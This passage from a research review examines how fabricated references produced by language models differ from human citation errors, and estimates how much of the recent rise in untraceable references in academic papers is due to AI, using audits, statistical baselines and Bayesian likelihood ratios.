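Works in other languages can be hard to match because a reference may translthe title when the database doesn't. The two titles may then have almost no letters in common, and the similarity score will be close to zero. Names from other alphabets can also be spelled in several ways, so the same Russian first name can become Yuri, Yury or Iurii. Abbonato's program looks up authors in three databases and treats any name that doesn't appear in all three as possibly fabricated, so it could flag a real author simply because two databases spell the name differently.

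Li and colleagues included 91 references in which they replaced an author's name with a nickname or another spelling. With structured data, CiteTracer recognised all of them as name variants. GPT-5.5 recognised 78%, Claude 4.7 Opus 53% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20%. These were artificial changes to papers listed in databases, so the test shows how systems handle unusual names but not how often they miss works published in other languages.

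Researchers have described this bias much better than they have measured it. The most useful figure comes from İlter, whose hand check found 19 real works that were missing from the databases and 13 fabricated references. Those references came from surveys of AI research, a field that the databases cover unusually well. In history or regional studies, real but unlisted works probably outnumber fabricated ones by a much wider margin. To measure the bias, someone would need to run a checker on references known to be correct, in several languages and from several kinds of publication, and compare how often it flagged each group.

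Until then, the number of flags in a paper is a much less reliable guide outside well-indexed fields. Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at any paper with three or four, which is sensible for the language-processing conferences they studied, where wrong flags are mostly isolated. But poor database coverage affects every similar source in a reference list, so a historian who cites nine regional reports could get nine flags without making a mistake.

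## Which error types separate machine from human mistakes?

Two kinds of error point fairly strongly to a language model. One is a real title credited to people who had nothing to do with it. The other is a nonexistent work attributed to a journal or conference whose contents are easy to check. Misspelled names, missing co-authors and wrong page numbers are almost no evidence either way, because people and ordinary software have produced them for decades.

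### Four conferences in 2021 and 2025

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) make the cleanest comparison. They checked references in papers from four high-performance computing conferences, comparing 2021, before ChatGPT, with 2025. Their program searched six databases for each reference. They looked up the unmatched ones by hand, opening the cited volume if a web search found nothing.

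They sorted wrong titles by severity. A minor error is a misspelled word or a few missing words. A rephrased title keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and the paper is still at the location the reference gives. In a "mysterious" citation, no paper has a similar title, and the cited location doesn't exist or holds an unrelated paper by other people.

| Error | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent or rephrased title | 0 | 38 |
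| Most of the authors wrong | 0 | 46 |
| Some authors missing or added | Present | More frequent |
| Misspelled names and minor title errors | Common | Common |

The 38 titles came from only 13 of the 353 papers, and the 46 author lists from 15. In one paper, more than half of the references were not at the cited location. The comparison therefore depends on about 15 groups of authors, a much smaller sample than the number of false references.

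A count of zero also doesn't show that these errors never happened before ChatGPT. If a share *p* of all papers contained one, the chance that *n* papers would all be free of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that if *n* papers contain no cases, we can be fairly confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. Bienz and colleagues don't state how many papers from 2021 they checked, but the proceedings ranged from fewer than 50 papers to more than 100, so the total was probably a few hundred. The upper limit would be 1.5% for 200 papers and about 0.9% for 350.

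In 2025, 3.7% of papers had a non-existent or rephrased title. None did in the 2021 sample, but older causes could still explain between a quarter and two fifths of the 2025 cases. The 2021 result is also compatible with Xu and colleagues' baseline of about 0.9%, since at that rate a sample of 200 papers would have none about one time in six.

The increase is unlikely to be chance. If there were 200 papers in 2021 and nothing had changed since, the probability that all 13 affected papers would fall in 2025 is about 0.3%. Faulty database records probably don't explain it either, because the program would have found the wrong title in the database and accepted it. Bienz and colleagues know of no other reason for human errors to have increased, but they didn't test for one. They also say nobody can prove that a language model produced a particular error.

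All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of AI, and no paper disclosed using it to generate references. But one reference included a link with ChatGPT's tag, a direct trace of AI use. The paper citing it acknowledged using AI only to correct grammar.

### Thirty fabrications in computing education

Denny and colleagues studied 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published over a longer period, from 2021 to April 2026. They first hand-classified the 828 references mentioned earlier, whose titles matched the publisher's records but whose authors did not seem to.

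| What the coders found | References |
|---|---|
| The printed reference was right and the database's copy was wrong | 229 |
| An error in the author field | 225 |
| An acceptable variant of a correct reference | 188 |
| A report by a working group or similar body | 150 |
| A typing error or other apparent human slip | 22 |
| An odd substitute for "et al.", such as "and al" | 14 |

More than a quarter of the apparent author errors were therefore database faults. Of the 225 real errors, by far the most common was leaving out authors, sometimes from the middle of the list.

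The researchers then added 239 references that seemed to cite a computing education venue but had no matching title. Of the resulting 464 candidates, 30 contained provably false details and had no valid publication record. Thirteen were wholly invented and 17 were hybrids. All 17 hybrids listed at least some fabricated authors, and in ten every author was wrong.

The wholly invented works had no real title to match, so they can't have been among the 225 author errors. At most 17 of those errors, or about 8%, could have been fabrications. Author errors in general are therefore poor evidence of AI use, but a replaced author list is much better evidence. Here are two of the false references.

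| Field | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Amber Arnold, Tracy Camp, Wendy DuBow, Ivory Johnson (all wrong) | Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil, Andrew Petersen (all wrong) |
| Title | K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA (right) | Conversing with Copilot (right, with its subtitle omitted here) |
| Year | 2023 (right) | 2024 (the paper came out in 2023) |
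| Venue | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2023 (right) | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2024 |
| Pages | 974–980 (no paper starts on page 974) | None given |

A reader could find either paper from its title, but a typing slip can't replace one group of people with another. "Stuart MacNeil" appears to be a garbled version of a well-known researcher's name in the field. Denny and colleagues found no record that the three people in the second reference had ever published together.

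All 30 false references were in papers from 2025 and 2026, although the search went back to 2021. If 3,000 of the 5,225 papers came out before 2025, the rule of three puts the earlier rate at no more than about 0.1% of papers. That limit applies only to fabrications this search could find, and the search would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal, for example. The coders also divided their work by year, so they knew each paper's age, which may have influenced close decisions.

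### Distorting a detail and replacing it

These two studies suggest that the kind of change separates machine from human errors better than the citation field in which it occurs. People usually distort a detail or leave it out, as with "Toppaz" for Topaz or a list that lacks its fourth author. A language model more often replaces the detail with a complete, plausible alternative, because it generates a likely name when it hasn't retained the right one.

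The difference is easy to see in a reference İlter describes, which credits a work to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. The closest real article is by Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others. Both wrong first names start with the right letter, as if something had filled them in from "C. Turan" and "N. Andersen". A person with only the initials could guess too, but would more likely look the names up or leave the initials alone. The reference also has the wrong title and journal.

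The rule has exceptions in both directions. People and ordinary software sometimes replace whole details:

- One reference in İlter's audit credits a 2023 *Nature* feature on generative AI to "Jo, A." instead of Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden. The illustrator was Paweł Jońca, so the name probably came from a web page that a program had misread. The abstract writer who turned "O uplavici" into a person made much the same mistake in the 19th century.
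- A reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM", a paper on predicting clicks. The authors, conference and year all fit their famous 2015 paper on a training method called Adam. Someone may have copied the Adam entry as a model and changed only the title.
- Another names its author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering" and its title as "Physically-based rendering". The journal, year and pages belong to a real article. A program that split the title in the wrong place would produce exactly this.

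The last two are on GPTZero's list of AI errors, discussed below, and a model could have produced either. But both have simple explanations that don't involve a model.

Models also omit and distort reference details. Rao and Callison-Burch found that models with web search mostly left fields out. Bienz and colleagues couldn't get ChatGPT 5 to invent a whole reference, but the references it gave consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

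The source of the wrong details can therefore help explain the error. If they all belong to one other real work, as with Kingma and Ba, somebody may have selected the wrong record or edited only part of an entry. If they come from several works or from none, those explanations no longer fit, and it becomes more likely that a model or a person invented the citation.

The number of wrong fields in a reference also helps a little. Li and colleagues found that the false references their program caught in rejected conference papers had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each. In the paediatric audit by Vargas-Origel and colleagues, only 12 of 119 faulty references had three or more errors. Kim and colleagues report that several defects per entry are normal among the real-world false references in their benchmark. But conference organisers had picked out the papers in Li's sample for containing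 fabricated references, which probably favoured the worst cases. Errors also accumulate when authors copy references from one another, so an entry with many errors may be the result of repeated human copying.

### Identifiers and placeholders

A DOI that leads to the wrong paper is weak evidence of machine confabulation when everything else in the reference is right, even though it looks like something a machine would make up. İlter found 41 references to real works with a faulty identifier, compared with 13 fabricated references. In 30 of the 41, the identifier belonged to a different work. Two others had identifiers beginning 10.5555, which the publisher ACM displays as if they were DOIs but has never registered, so they can't lead anywhere. Nobody knows what caused most of the rest. They come from 2025 and 2026, so language models may have produced some of them.

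Sakai and colleagues give an older example, a 2019 report on safe exploration in machine learning. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar omit its first author, Alex Ray, and hundreds of papers have repeated a wrong arXiv number for it. A checker that treats a mismatched identifier as a sign of AI would misjudge everyone who copied that number.

Placeholders are harder to judge. NeurIPS papers from 2025 cite works by "Firstname Lastname and Others" and by "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and some give preprint numbers such as "2305.XXXX". Ansari treats the first as a clear sign that a model failed to fill in a template. That may be right, especially since the title in that entry is also wrong. But people also put placeholders in drafts and forget to remove them, as hundreds of authors did with Elsevier's sample reference. A placeholder shows that nobody proofread the entry, which could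 happen whether a model or a person wrote it.

### GPTZero's distinction between human and AI errors

Several of these examples come from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. GPTZero is a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references. It scanned 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff checked each flagged reference before publishing a list of 100.

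The company calls a reference a "vibe citation" if it probably resulted from generative AI. It names errors that it considers common in model output and rare in human writing:

- combining or paraphrasing the titles, authors or identifiers of real sources
- making up the authors, title, identifier or venue
- expanding an initial into a first name, adding or dropping authors, or paraphrasing the title.

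Misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers or identifiers don't count, because a person could plausibly have caused them.

Much of this agrees with the evidence from Bienz and colleagues and Denny and colleagues, but dropped authors don't belong on the list. Omissions were the most common author error in Denny's sample, and both missing and extra authors appeared in 2021. Sauvayre's Google Scholar records from 2017 had both faults too. GPTZero's own illustration is inconsistent on this point, since it shows a reference with a missing author as "flawed" rather than hallucinated. Kim and colleagues included partial author lists in their benchmark but couldn't trace that type to any documented hallucinated reference.

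Shmatko and colleagues also give no figures for how rarely people make the other errors. In The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero's Alex Cui says that incorrect citations existed before AI but that AI has made them more frequent. He is probably right, but an increase in the total doesn't show which errors people rarely make.

One listed paper, on a system called AutoSciDACT, credited Mehdi Azabou, Micah Weber, Wenlin Ma and others with a 2022 preprint called "Mineclip", but the number in the reference led to an unrelated article. Its authors told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and a different group of co-authors.

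It is unclear from the reply what generated the reference. A correct first author with invented co-authors is typical of models, as Topaz and colleagues found. But the reply also shows that the authors had a real source in mind, which nobody could have told from the printed entry, because a badly garbled reference can look identical to an invented one. GPTZero had found no matching title or authors, and Ansari cites the entry as an example of total fabrication.

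Another entry on the list cites a "preprint, 2024" by Yunwen Lei and three co-authors. GPTZero found no paper with that title, although the same four people had written another paper together. A citation to an unposted manuscript, or to a paper under an earlier title, could produce the same result. Shmatko and colleagues warn that unpublished works can't always be matched to an online source.

### Classifications without a human comparison

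Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 references into five types.

| Type | References | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No overlap with any real work |
| Partial corruption | 27 | A mixture of real and false details |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | A valid identifier that belongs to another paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | Template text left in the entry |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible title that doesn't exist |

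This is a useful description of what got past reviewers, but it can't separate machine errors from human ones. Every reference was on the list because GPTZero had already attributed it to AI. Ansari had no matching set of false references from before ChatGPT, and did all the coding alone. If 66% of older false references were also wholly invented, that figure wouldn't help distinguish the two kinds of error.

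Ansari found "compound" failure in all 100 references, meaning that each had features of more than one type. But the method assigned every reference both a primary and a secondary type, so the result was bound to be close to 100%. The most common secondary type, in 63 cases, was a title that sounds plausible for its subject. Real titles also sound plausible, as do titles that people invent or misremember. The overlaps follow from the way a model fills each field with something likely, though Ansari reads them as a layered "deception strategy".

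Li and colleagues use the word "hallucinated" even more broadly. CiteTracer, the program described earlier, has six codes under that label, for errors in the title, authors, venue, year, identifier and remaining details such as pages. Even dropping or reordering authors counts. De Lacey and colleagues found errors in medical journals from 1984 that would count as hallucinated by this standard.

The codes help an editor see which field to correct, and Li and colleagues warn against treating errors as proof of intentional misconduct. But when Denny and colleagues adapted this classification for their first round of coding, all 225 author errors fell under "hallucinated", and at least 208 of them failed the stricter test applied next. *CiteAudit* also counts omitted authors, but it defines hallucinated citations as entirely fabricated, in contrast to incomplete ones.

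Li and colleagues also gave GPTZero's program 1,122 references that they had altered, and it flagged 67%. GPTZero says it catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The test's broad definition may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain why the program also flagged 37% of the correct references. GPTZero does say its false alarm rate is higher, and humans had checked its published list.

A narrower definition avoids most of these difficulties. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only works that don't exist and author lists that differ substantially from the real ones. These are close to the two categories that had no cases in Bienz's 2021 sample. The paper leaves out wrong years and venues, small variations in names, and preprints that have since become journal articles.

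### One false reference or several

Most affected papers have only one or two false references, though some have many more. People often assume, however, that a single false reference could be an accident and that several must be the work of a machine.

| Study | Affected papers | Papers with one false reference | Most in one paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 51 | 22 | 13 |
| Denny and colleagues | 14 | At least 8 | At least 7 |
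| İlter | 4 | 2 | 7 |

GPTZero's list names 51 papers, although its heading and Ansari both give the number as 53. Of the listed papers, 25 have two false references. Anyone who ignored papers with a single false reference would miss about half of the cases in these studies. Automated flags show a similar pattern, since Sakai and colleagues found only one or two in 199 of their 295 affected papers.

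Several false references in one paper suggest a common cause. If false references were isolated accidents that affected one reference in 3,000, roughly the rate that Xu and colleagues found, a paper with 50 references would have about a 1 in 60 chance of containing one and about a 1 in 7,200 chance of containing two or more. Among the 4,841 papers that GPTZero scanned, the expected number with two or more would be less than one, but the list has 29.

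But a language model is only one possible common cause of a paper's errors. An author who makes up sources will probably do so more than once. An author who never checks references will let through errors of every kind, and one who copies a block of references from a bad preprint will copy all its mistakes too. İlter noticed that the two papers with the most fabrications also had the most errors of other types. One had six of the 41 faulty identifiers, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work. This pattern is consistent with either heavy use of a model or general carelessness.

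The content of a cluster of errors can be more informative than its size. In one of İlter's papers, two invented co-authors of a real preprint appear again in a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. In the other, references credit two real systems to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily". Independent slips are unlikely to produce the same invented names twice, or two pairs of such common names. İlter considers human slips a less plausible explanation for these clusters but says that the names don't establish the cause. A person making up references could also reuse names, but would have little apparent reason to invent authors for a real paper.

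The number of false references in a paper is a poor measure of how much its author relied on AI. Ansari suggests that papers with one or two reflect light use, for polishing or filling gaps, and that papers with four or more reflect heavy reliance. But the number that reaches print also depends on how carefully the author checked the references. One author could ask a chatbot for 40 references, correct 39 and miss one, while another could ask for five and paste them all in unread.

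Russinovich and colleagues found many more clusters of false references than GPTZero did. By their definition, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two likely false references, and a few had five or more. GPTZero's list covers about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned. The studies used different methods, and GPTZero published only confirmed cases while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones, so the true share may be somewhere in between.

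### Grading the signs

In the table below, a strong sign is an error that a language model would make much more often than a person or ordinary software. An uninformative sign is about as likely to come from a person or ordinary software as from a model. These grades are judgements, because no study has measured how often people and models make each error under the same conditions. The grades concern what first produced the reference. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent 2024 conference paper listed in Google Scholar and cited by more than one paper, so an author can easily copy a machine's error without using AI.

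| Sign | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A real title with most or all of its authors replaced by unconnected people | Strong | None in 2021 and 46 in 2025 in Bienz and colleagues; every hybrid in Denny and colleagues had fabricated authors, and all date from 2025 or 2026. Weaker if the names all come from one other real record |
| A non-existent work in a venue whose contents are fully searchable | Strong | No such works in the 2021 proceedings, some at all four conferences in 2025. Weaker if older papers or databases contain the same entry |
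| The same invented or generic names on several references | Strong, but rarely studied | Two papers in İlter |
| A wrong first name with the right initial | Weak | Fits how models fill gaps, but nobody has measured how often people do it |
| A reworded title for a real work | Weak | Absent in 2021 in Bienz's sample, but cite buttons and renamed preprints also cause it |
| Three or more wrong fields in one reference | Weak | Common in rejected papers and rare in a 1999 audit, though the samples aren't comparable |
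| Several false references in one paper | Weak | Suggests a common cause, which could be a model, copying, carelessness or invention |
| Placeholder text | Weak | Models leave it, and so did authors who used Elsevier's template |
| A wrong identifier on an otherwise correct reference | Uninformative | 41 cases in İlter; hundreds of papers copied one wrong arXiv number |
| One or two authors missing or added | Uninformative | Present in 2021; omissions were the most common author error in Denny's sample |
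| A misspelled name, or a wrong year, volume or page | Uninformative | Common in audits since the 1970s, and models make errors in the same fields |
| Only one false reference in the paper | Uninformative | True of 22 of the 51 papers on GPTZero's list |

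## How much of the recent rise in untraceable references is due to AI?

AI probably caused most of the recent rise. Untraceable references increased in several large collections of papers at about the same time, and hand checks suggest that the additional ones largely cite works that don't exist. People also cited untraceable works before ChatGPT, so only part of the recent total is above the old rate. That part is roughly 45% to 90%, depending mainly on which errors researchers count.

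Researchers can estimate how much of the rise is due to AI without deciding where any single reference came from. Suppose a city usually has 100 deaths a week and has 150 in a week of extreme heat. The heat probably caused about 50 of them, even if no doctor can say which 50. Similarly, researchers can subtract the rate of untraceable references before AI tools from the current rate, as long as nothing else that affects the rate has changed.

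### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues applied this reasoning to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (preprints in biology), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences and law), and a random 10% of the biomedical journal articles in PubMed Central.

The title matching described earlier used lenient rules, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues give in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. For example, a title passed if it was within three character edits of a real one. A work that Google Scholar listed only from other papers' reference lists passed if it had at least three citations. The method therefore probably undercounts false references.

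The unmatched rate was fairly stable in all four collections until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier baseline to formatting errors and works missing from the databases, and they count everything above it as machine-made. They measured the excess with a regression that compares each month with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and controls for the mix of cited journals and other venues. Without that control, the rise could simply reflect authors citing poorly indexed journals more often.

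| Collection | Excess in August 2025, as a share of references | Estimated number of excess references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the estimated references. Its count seems to be scaled up from the 10% sample, which has fewer than 300,000 references a month.

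The researchers estimated the 2025 total at 146,932 by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extending it over the last four months of the year. "About 150,000" would be fairer, since those months are projected and the largest component comes from a sample. A false reference may also be counted twice if it appears in both a bioRxiv preprint and the published article, but the method checks only titles, so it misses real titles credited to the wrong people.

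### What the extra references look like

Nobody can pick out the individual references that make up the excess, so describing them takes an extra step. For each quarter, Zhao and colleagues calculate the probability *p* that an unmatched reference is machine-made:

*p* = excess rate / (excess rate + baseline rate)

If the baseline is 0.3% and the excess is also 0.3%, *p* is 0.5. Every unmatched reference from that quarter gets the same *p*, whatever it looks like. The probability that it is an ordinary failure is 1 − *p*. For references from before ChatGPT, *p* is zero by definition.

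Suppose ordinary unmatched references list four authors on average, and unmatched references from a quarter with *p* = 0.5 list 3.5. The machine-made half must then average three. A regression does this calculation for all the quarters together. It assumes that the characteristics of ordinary unmatched references haven't changed since 2022, which is reasonable but hard to check.

By this method, authors named in the extra references were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile than authors named in comparable real references. Those who did match tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations. The extra references also listed fewer authors each. In many fields the last author is usually the most senior, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the extra references.

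A language model that fills in likely names would produce references like these. But a person inventing a reference might also choose a famous name and list few authors, and the researchers had no human-invented references for comparison. These traits are therefore better evidence that the references are false than that a machine made them.

The link with AI writing is more direct evidence about the cause. The researchers ran 127,182 arXiv abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Subfields with more estimated AI writing had a larger excess of untraceable references, with a correlation of 0.44 (0.36 with a second detection method). Individual papers showed the same tendency. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. It could also arise partly because authors who use AI to write are less careful in general, or because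 fast-moving subfields both use more AI and cite newer works that databases lack.

In the most useful check, eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share that didn't exist matched *p* to within the margin of error, which for 100 references is up to about ten percentage points either way. This is good evidence that the excess references are to non-existent works, and that most of the baseline references are to real works that the software failed to find. If many of the baseline references had also been to non-existent works, the students would have found more false references than *p* predicts.

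### What share of all cases is new?

The formula for *p* can be rewritten to work with any two rates:

share above baseline = (current rate − baseline rate) / current rate

Xu and colleagues, whose conference data supplied the baseline discussed earlier, found that 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase over the earlier rate accounts for (1.61 − 0.89) / 1.61, or about 45%, of the affected papers from 2025, which is around 105 of roughly 235.

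This baseline includes 2023 and 2024, when authors could already use ChatGPT. If AI caused some of the errors in those years, the baseline is too high, which makes the 45% estimate too low. The yearly rates limit how far off the estimate can be, at least if ordinary errors haven't become rarer since. Using the lowest yearly rate, 0.76%, as the baseline would give a share of 53%, and using the highest, 0.98%, would give 39%.

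The definition of an invalid reference matters much more. Xu and colleagues' count, for example, includes real works cited under badly wrong titles, such as the AugMix paper. Errors that occur at a steady rate add equally to the baseline and the current rate. They leave the difference between the two unchanged but increase the total, which lowers the share attributed to AI. A stricter definition excludes many of these errors and so raises that share.

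Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. From about 740,000 references, they selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, searched databases for the titles, and checked the unmatched ones by hand. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.06% in 2025, so the increase accounts for only 21% of the 2025 rate. But the share with a confirmed false reference rose from 0.28% (20 papers) to 2.59% (275 papers), and that increase accounts for 89% of the 2025 rate. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had a confirmed false reference.

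The same figures also show why an excess of unmatched references needs checking by hand. In 2025, about 400 more papers had an unmatched reference than would have at the 2024 rate, but only about 250 more had a confirmed false one. More than a third of the rise in unmatched references therefore had a cause other than false references, unless the hand check, which gave authors the benefit of the doubt, missed many of them.

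Denny et al. and Bienz et al. used even stricter definitions and found no such errors in their older papers. Under the formula, every recent case would therefore count as new, but their samples of older papers are too small to establish that the earlier rate was zero.

### The *Lancet* audit

In the *Lancet* letter used as an example at the start, Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the researchers kept only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one article's database record.

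Their software compared that record with the details in the reference. If the two didn't match, and the reference passed several filters for false alarms, the software searched for the title in four databases. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title appeared under another identifier. About 91% of the software's findings were correct.

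The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Most of these papers had only one or two, but a paper about urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 references that the team checked. All 18 named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow subject.

Tay distinguishes two measures of the increase. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about sixfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and reached 1 in 277 in early 2026. The often quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. This rise is larger partly because it compares all of 2023 with a single quarter late in 2025.

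| What the researchers counted | Earlier rate | Later rate | Share above the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an unmatched reference (Sakai and colleagues) | 14.3% in 2024 | 18.06% in 2025 | 21% |
| Papers with an untraceable work or a badly wrong title (Xu and colleagues) | 0.89% in 2020–2024 | 1.61% in 2025 | 45% |
| Papers with a fabricated reference (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.035% in 2023 | 0.22% in 2025 | 84% |
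| Papers with a confirmed false reference (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% in 2024 | 2.59% in 2025 | 89% |

The last two shares are probably too low as estimates of AI's part, because both earlier periods came after ChatGPT's release and may already include some of ChatGPT's errors.

The *Lancet* audit and the study by Zhao and colleagues both found that the rate rose, but Zhao's estimate of the number of false references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone is twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. Much of the gap is probably due to the *Lancet* audit excluding references without a PubMed number. Its filters must have removed other false references too. The students' hand check supports the higher estimate, but it included only 100 references from PubMed Central, too few to settle the exact number.

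### Could something else explain the rise?

A change in how publishers format references, or in how software reads them, could make more searches fail, but a single change is unlikely to have raised the rate in all four of Zhao's collections within months, because they supply references in different forms. Most of arXiv's came from authors' source files, bioRxiv's from the site's processed text, and SSRN's from Crossref. SSRN had also recently taken in many papers from outside the social sciences, but the rise remained when the researchers excluded them.

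Slow indexing is a more serious possibility. Authors cite recent work, and a database may not list an article until months after it appears, so references in the newest papers would fail to match more often even if nothing else had changed. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this separately, but they hand-checked references from the third quarter of 2025, when slow indexing should have had the largest effect, and students searching the open web would have found many of the articles missing from the database. Xu's and Sakai's teams also looked up their unmatched references by hand. In the *Lancet* audit, about 9% of the findings were wrong for any reason, far too few to produce a twelvefold rise. Slow indexing may add a little to the excess, but it can't be the main cause.

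Sources in other languages caused some failures. Zhao and colleagues noticed them among the unmatched references from PubMed Central, where authors had sometimes translated the titles. They therefore excluded any venue that appeared in the references fewer than ten times before 2023. This removes many obscure foreign journals, along with any journal that a language model made up. It doesn't rule out a rise in translated titles from well-known foreign journals, though the hand check should have identified most of those references as real. Foreign-language sources are an even weaker explanation for the conferences that Sakai's team studied, because the references they checked mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, where most papers are in English.

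Paper mills are much harder to rule out. CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* team found patterns consistent with them, including 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The team names paper mills and changes in journal indexing as possible contributors to the rise. Zhao's group found that authors who cited non-existent works had fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, and that their output had since grown unusually fast. These authors could be customers of paper mills or inexperienced researchers who had started using AI.

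However, paper mills probably don't account for most of the rise. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references were unmatched grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) grew by 3.6 points. Selective conferences such as EMNLP and NeurIPS, which are unlikely to attract mill papers, also had many affected papers. Mills can also use chatbots to write their papers, so both explanations can be true of the same paper. The published data can't show whether a mill or an honest author used the AI.

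The timing fits AI as the cause only loosely. The steepest rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The *Lancet* team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, but this lag can't explain the delay on arXiv, which posts papers without peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise depended on the arrival of chatbots that search the web and AI research assistants that add citations automatically. Xu and colleagues also point to AI agents that write whole sections of a paper. Since search generally makes a model's references more accurate, the reason may be that many more authors began to let AI supply their references. Nobody has tested these ideas, and Xu and colleagues say that their data don't establish a cause.

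Badalova and Mayr, who compare the studies by Topaz's and Zhao's teams, also note that neither study shows where any individual reference came from. Some of the excess comes from authors who never used AI but copied a machine-made reference from another paper or Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of Google Scholar entries for works known only from other papers' reference lists has risen steeply since 2024.

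## What can the errors in one document show about whether AI was used?

A false reference makes it more likely that an author used AI. How much more likely depends on what else could have caused the error and how common AI use is in similar documents. Even strong evidence usually concerns only that one reference. It doesn't show that a model wrote the text, or which author used the model. Saved chats, drafts and other working records can often provide better evidence on both points.

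### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

The shares in the previous section describe whole collections of papers. For a single case, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

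The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios for traces such as glass, fibres and DNA. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to make them the standard approach in nearly sixty European laboratories. ENFSI (2016), the network behind the plan, has published an introduction for lawyers. In England and Wales, under the Forensic Science Regulator's current guidance, *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), experts report the ratio and the court decides how probable each explanation is, because that depends on everything else in the case. Someone who checks references for a journal could likewise report the ratio and leave the prior odds to the editor.

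### A worked example

The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose a program can't find a match for the title of one reference in a computer science paper. Either the author took the reference from a language model without checking it, or the reference came from somewhere else.

In the title comparison described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that 50.3% of model-generated references failed to match, compared with 0.4% of references in published papers. The likelihood ratio is 50.3 / 0.4, or about 126.

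Suppose also that authors take 1 in 1,000 references unchecked from a model. Out of 100,000 references, 100 would come from a model, and about 50 of those would fail to match. About 400 of the other 99,900 would fail too. A model would therefore have supplied 50 of the 450 unmatched references, or 11%. If authors took 1 in 100 references from a model, the figure would be 56%.

Checking the reference by hand can then give much stronger evidence. Reading it in the PDF rules out extraction errors. After Xu and colleagues removed those errors, only 0.12% of published references remained unmatched, which would raise the ratio to about 440. If a full search confirms that the work doesn't exist, the relevant rate is even lower, since they found only 603 untraceable references among 2,199,409, or about 1 in 3,650. If references from other sources are false at that rate, the ratio is about 1,835.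 The probability that a model supplied the reference is then about 65% if 1 in 1,000 references come from a model, and 95% if 1 in 100 do.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the example, the probability that an unmatched reference came from a model was 11% or 56%, depending on the version. Concluding that it is 99.6% because only 0.4% of published references fail to match is a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability that an ordinary reference fails to match (0.4%) with the probability that an unmatched reference is ordinary (89% in the first version).

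The fallacy is easiest to see when the prior probability is tiny. The 2022 security paper that cited a nonexistent article on "scalable enclaves" came out before ChatGPT. If the prior probability that a chatbot supplied that reference was one in a million, a likelihood ratio of 1,835 would raise it only to about 0.2%.

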